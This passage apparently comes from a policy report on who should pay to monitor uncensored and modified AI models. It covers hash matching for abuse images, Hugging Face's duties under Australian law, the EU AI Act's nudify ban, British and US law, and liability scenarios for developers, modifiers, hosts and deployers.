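Even so, donors pay for some of the searching. In *Stop nudifying deepfakes*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asks the public for tips and money to help it find "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The DSA gives such researchers a right to platforms' data. X refused the group's request, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, while Apple and Google made their app store data fairly easy to get. Early tests suggested that obvious nudify tools were hard to find in those two stores.

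### Child sexual abuse images

American companies must report child sexual abuse images that they learn about, but federal law doesn't require them to search. Many search anyway, mostly by hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded picture and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Microsoft helped develop a widely used version, PhotoDNA, in 2009 and gave it away. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for these images received 36.2 million reports, nearly all from online companies.

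This precedent fits the payer explanation badly, because most of the children in the pictures are not the companies' customers and no law required the search. But the search is cheap, hardly anyone disputes the results, and the company can delete what it finds. A reputation for hosting such images would also ruin the company. A company that monitored uncensored language models would have few of these advantages.

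Britain is now using law to extend hash matching to intimate images of adults. Its Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that companies must remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report and stop people from uploading it again. Digital Watch said the government's plan would allow fines of 10% of global revenue. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains that ministers can also create a register that shares the images' hashes with internet companies. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to add protections, so those without hash matching presumably had to get it quickly.

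A model host could do something similar by keeping the hashes of models it has deleted and blocking identical files. But an ordinary file hash changes completely when someone compresses a model, and compressed copies outnumber the originals. A host would need a tool that tolerates small changes to weights, as PhotoDNA does with pictures.

Law can also prevent monitoring. A tester may have to produce child sexual abuse material to find out whether an image model will generate it, and producing it is a crime. Digit reported that British developers couldn't test their models for this reason. The new Act lets ministers authorize suitable organizations to possess such models for testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The law therefore caused part of the gap in monitoring for this kind of harm, regardless of who pays.

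### Hugging Face under Australian law

In late 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from its Hub to make sexual images of children, some of them real children. Because of that warning, Hugging Face's terms require all account holders to take precautions when they upload. The company must enforce those terms whenever it learns of a violation, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

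According to a letter from eSafety (2026), a "model distribution platform" may have to set terms of use, give users a way to report violations, and run systems that "disrupt and deter" people from sharing abuse material. A second Australian code, which covers pornography among other things, excuses these platforms from assessing their own risks (eSafety, *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, 2025).

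If the payer explanation is right, Hugging Face should have started paying for checks, but there is little outward sign that it did. In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most popular demonstrations in each of 14 categories on the Hub and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for explicit content, and none checked users' requests. In their separate experiment with fake image editors, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The audit covered only safeguards the demonstrations' makers had written, so it would have missed any checks Hugging Face ran itself.

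The fine is large enough to matter, so its size isn't the obvious problem. A company that saw a 1% chance each year of the maximum fine should be willing to pay up to A$495,000 a year to remove that risk. On the earlier estimate, the computing needed to test every new original uncensored language model would cost about US$12,600 a year. Staff would cost far more, and image models need different tests.

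However, much of the duty begins only when Hugging Face becomes aware of a violation, including through its own safety work. A host that looks harder finds more violations that it must act on. It may therefore be better off not looking if the regulator rarely discovers the violations the host has missed.

Public pressure on Hugging Face grew after the audit. Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked the company what it had done about the findings. She also asked about its reported statement that it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner referred the company to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. Such pressure costs the company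 little unless customers leave or a regulator acts.

Australia also acted against the nudify services themselves. After an official warning, a British company withdrew three of them, which had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. When eSafety later took action against another provider that hadn't answered its messages, it reported that the three services had reopened under a new owner, apparently with some changes.

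### Charging the original developer

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban in July 2026, and it took effect on December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the main provisions. A developer may not release a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, so a startup with €2 million in revenue would pay at most €140,000.

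The original developer's responsibility for derivatives depends partly on what counts as a significant modification. If further training or direct editing of the weights counts, that responsibility may largely end once someone else modifies the model this way. But the developer may have to make its safeguards harder to remove if a change that takes two typed commands doesn't count. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines for the ban. It is taking comments on a draft until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

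The introduction to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), suggests that lawmakers didn't expect developers to do what they can't. When someone gets around a safeguard, the developer's response has to be reasonable given how it released the system, and the introduction gives open-source release as an example. The same passage mentions tracking misuse as a possible measure, but only for developers that still control their systems, for instance through a website.

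The ban doesn't cover scam letters or bomb instructions. Other parts of the AI Act apply to general-purpose models but exempt open-source developers from some of the paperwork. Developers of the most powerful models must test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents even if they publish the weights. These rules give them a reason to test, before release, what happens when somebody removes the safeguards, but no clear duty to track modified versions for years afterward.

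Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates services, so a developer that only publishes weights is largely outside it. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says ministers could extend many of the Act's duties to providers of "AI services". Another law firm, Wiggin, describes a power to make rules about the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences", which include fraud and terrorism. Of all these laws, this comes closest to covering the scam letters, but it may not apply to a model running on a fraudster's own laptop.

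No US federal law makes developers generally liable for versions of their models that other people modify. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but it does not require them to track modified copies. A fraud victim could sue the developer, but could rarely prove which model wrote the fraudulent letter. A regulator can avoid this problem by penalizing the release of an unsafe model, even if no one can trace a particular crime to it.

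Suppose a law made developers pay for all the harm done with derivatives of their models. In an invented example, a developer earns $2 million a year from an open-weight model, the model's derivatives cause $3 million of harm, and monitoring costs $1 million.

| Developer's choice | Result if monitoring prevents 20% of the harm | Result if it prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Release without monitoring | Loses $1 million | Loses $1 million |
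| Release and monitor | Loses $1.4 million | Gains $400,000 |
| Don't release | $0 | $0 |

A developer facing liability buys monitoring only if the monitoring works well. Otherwise the developer keeps the weights private, much as the nudify company left Australia, and honest users lose the model. Deleting a model leaves many copies in circulation, so liability alone may not create a buyer for monitoring.

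### Charging the person who modifies the model

Under the AI Act, a "provider" includes anyone who develops a system and releases it under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge" (quoted in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 key definitions*). A hobbyist, like a company, can therefore break the new ban by putting a nudify tool online.

But the ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model on its own as only a component of a system. Someone who uploads only the weights may not have made a system, though adding a web page where visitors can upload photographs clearly makes one. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, made a related objection months before the ban took effect, arguing that it targeted apps while the tools were further upstream, on Hugging Face.

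Most modifiers also fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals can take only a few minutes and uses far less computing power than that, so the test misses some of the most dangerous changes.

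The new British offenses go further and cover making, adapting, possessing and supplying image generators for child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images. According to Osborne Clarke, a generator can be "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to include weights. Making a generator for child abuse images can bring up to five years in prison. But somebody must have made or adapted the model for that use, so a language model isn't covered merely because it doesn't refuse requests.

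American federal law punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, but that offense doesn't cover the model that made them.

Fining people who modify models would probably deter some of them, but they wouldn't buy monitoring, because they already know what they changed. Many use anonymous accounts, so the police would have to pay someone to find them, and fines are hard to collect from people in other countries.

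### Charging the host

A host is easier to find than someone who modifies a model, and it can delete a file from its own site. But the DSA generally doesn't make hosts liable for users' files until they know about illegal content, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. As in Australia, a host can therefore save money by not looking for such content.

The DSA's duties to assess risks and pay for audits apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reports about 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below that threshold, though the EU's count would also include visitors without accounts. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap for sexual deepfakes, most of which are on small and often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the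 European Parliament and found 50 depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. They want the EU to cover misuse of open-weight models and to place duties on hosts and payment companies.

Regulators have started with bigger companies. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the ban took effect, the Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reached people through their platforms.

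In Britain, a site that lets users share files with one another generally has to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and this duty probably applies to the Hub. The Crime and Policing Act also makes a company criminally responsible for a wider range of offenses by its senior managers. In *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law firm Clyde & Co expects this to push companies toward stronger monitoring and reporting systems. Law firms have an interest in saying so, but a manager who personally knew about an illegal image generator and kept supplying it would have good reason to worry.

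The 48-hour removal rules in Britain and the United States apply to intimate images, so a host could delete every reported picture on time and still leave the model that made them online. In the United States, Section 230 probably protects hosts from many lawsuits over files that users upload, though it is less clear how the law treats a host that runs the model itself.

Stricter rules could also lead people to move models to hosts that ignore the rules. The people who moved deepfake models from Civitai to the Hub, for example, could move them again. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to foreign developers that release models in the EU, but to enforce it, a regulator still needs assets to seize or a website to block.

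### Charging the business that deploys the model

The bank from the earlier examples could use an uncensored model to summarize customers' letters without breaking the EU's new ban. The ban applies to a deployer (a business or person that uses an AI system) only if they use the system to make the forbidden images. The AI Act has broader duties for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have delayed many of them until 2027 and 2028.

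Britain plans to bring chatbots under its rules on illegal content, according to MLex. In the United States, a customer harmed by a bank's chatbot can already sue the bank, and consumer protection agencies can investigate.

These duties make the bank bear more of its own customers' losses, so they should increase sales of red-teaming and filters. The duties give the bank no reason to pay for tests of models it doesn't use.

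### The case against such duties

A duty to monitor would take a larger share of a small host's income than of a large one's. Testing every upload to the Hub for a year would cost about $2.8 million in computing, by the earlier estimate. NVIDIA, Hugging Face's buyer, could afford that, but a university or nonprofit that runs a smaller site might close the site rather than pay for testing. That could leave fewer places to share models, owned by richer companies.

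A host that faces a large fine for leaving up a dangerous model, but no penalty for deleting a harmless one, will also delete too many models, including some with lawful uses. EU lawmakers acknowledged that even the nudify ban interferes with freedom of expression, but defended it as narrow because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people. They also said it shouldn't stop developers from building systems technically capable of producing such images.

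Lawmakers would have more trouble drawing such a line for fraud. An intimate image of a real woman who never agreed to it is recognizably what the law forbids. But a message from a grandchild asking for money may be genuine or a scam, and the same model can write both.

A government could instead charge companies for monitoring without making them liable for everything that strangers do. The DSA already lets the Commission charge the largest platforms a yearly fee to fund their supervision, capped at 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income, or €500,000 on €1 billion. A similar fee on large model developers and hosts could fund an independent monitor, and no company would save money by leaving its competitors to pay for the monitoring.
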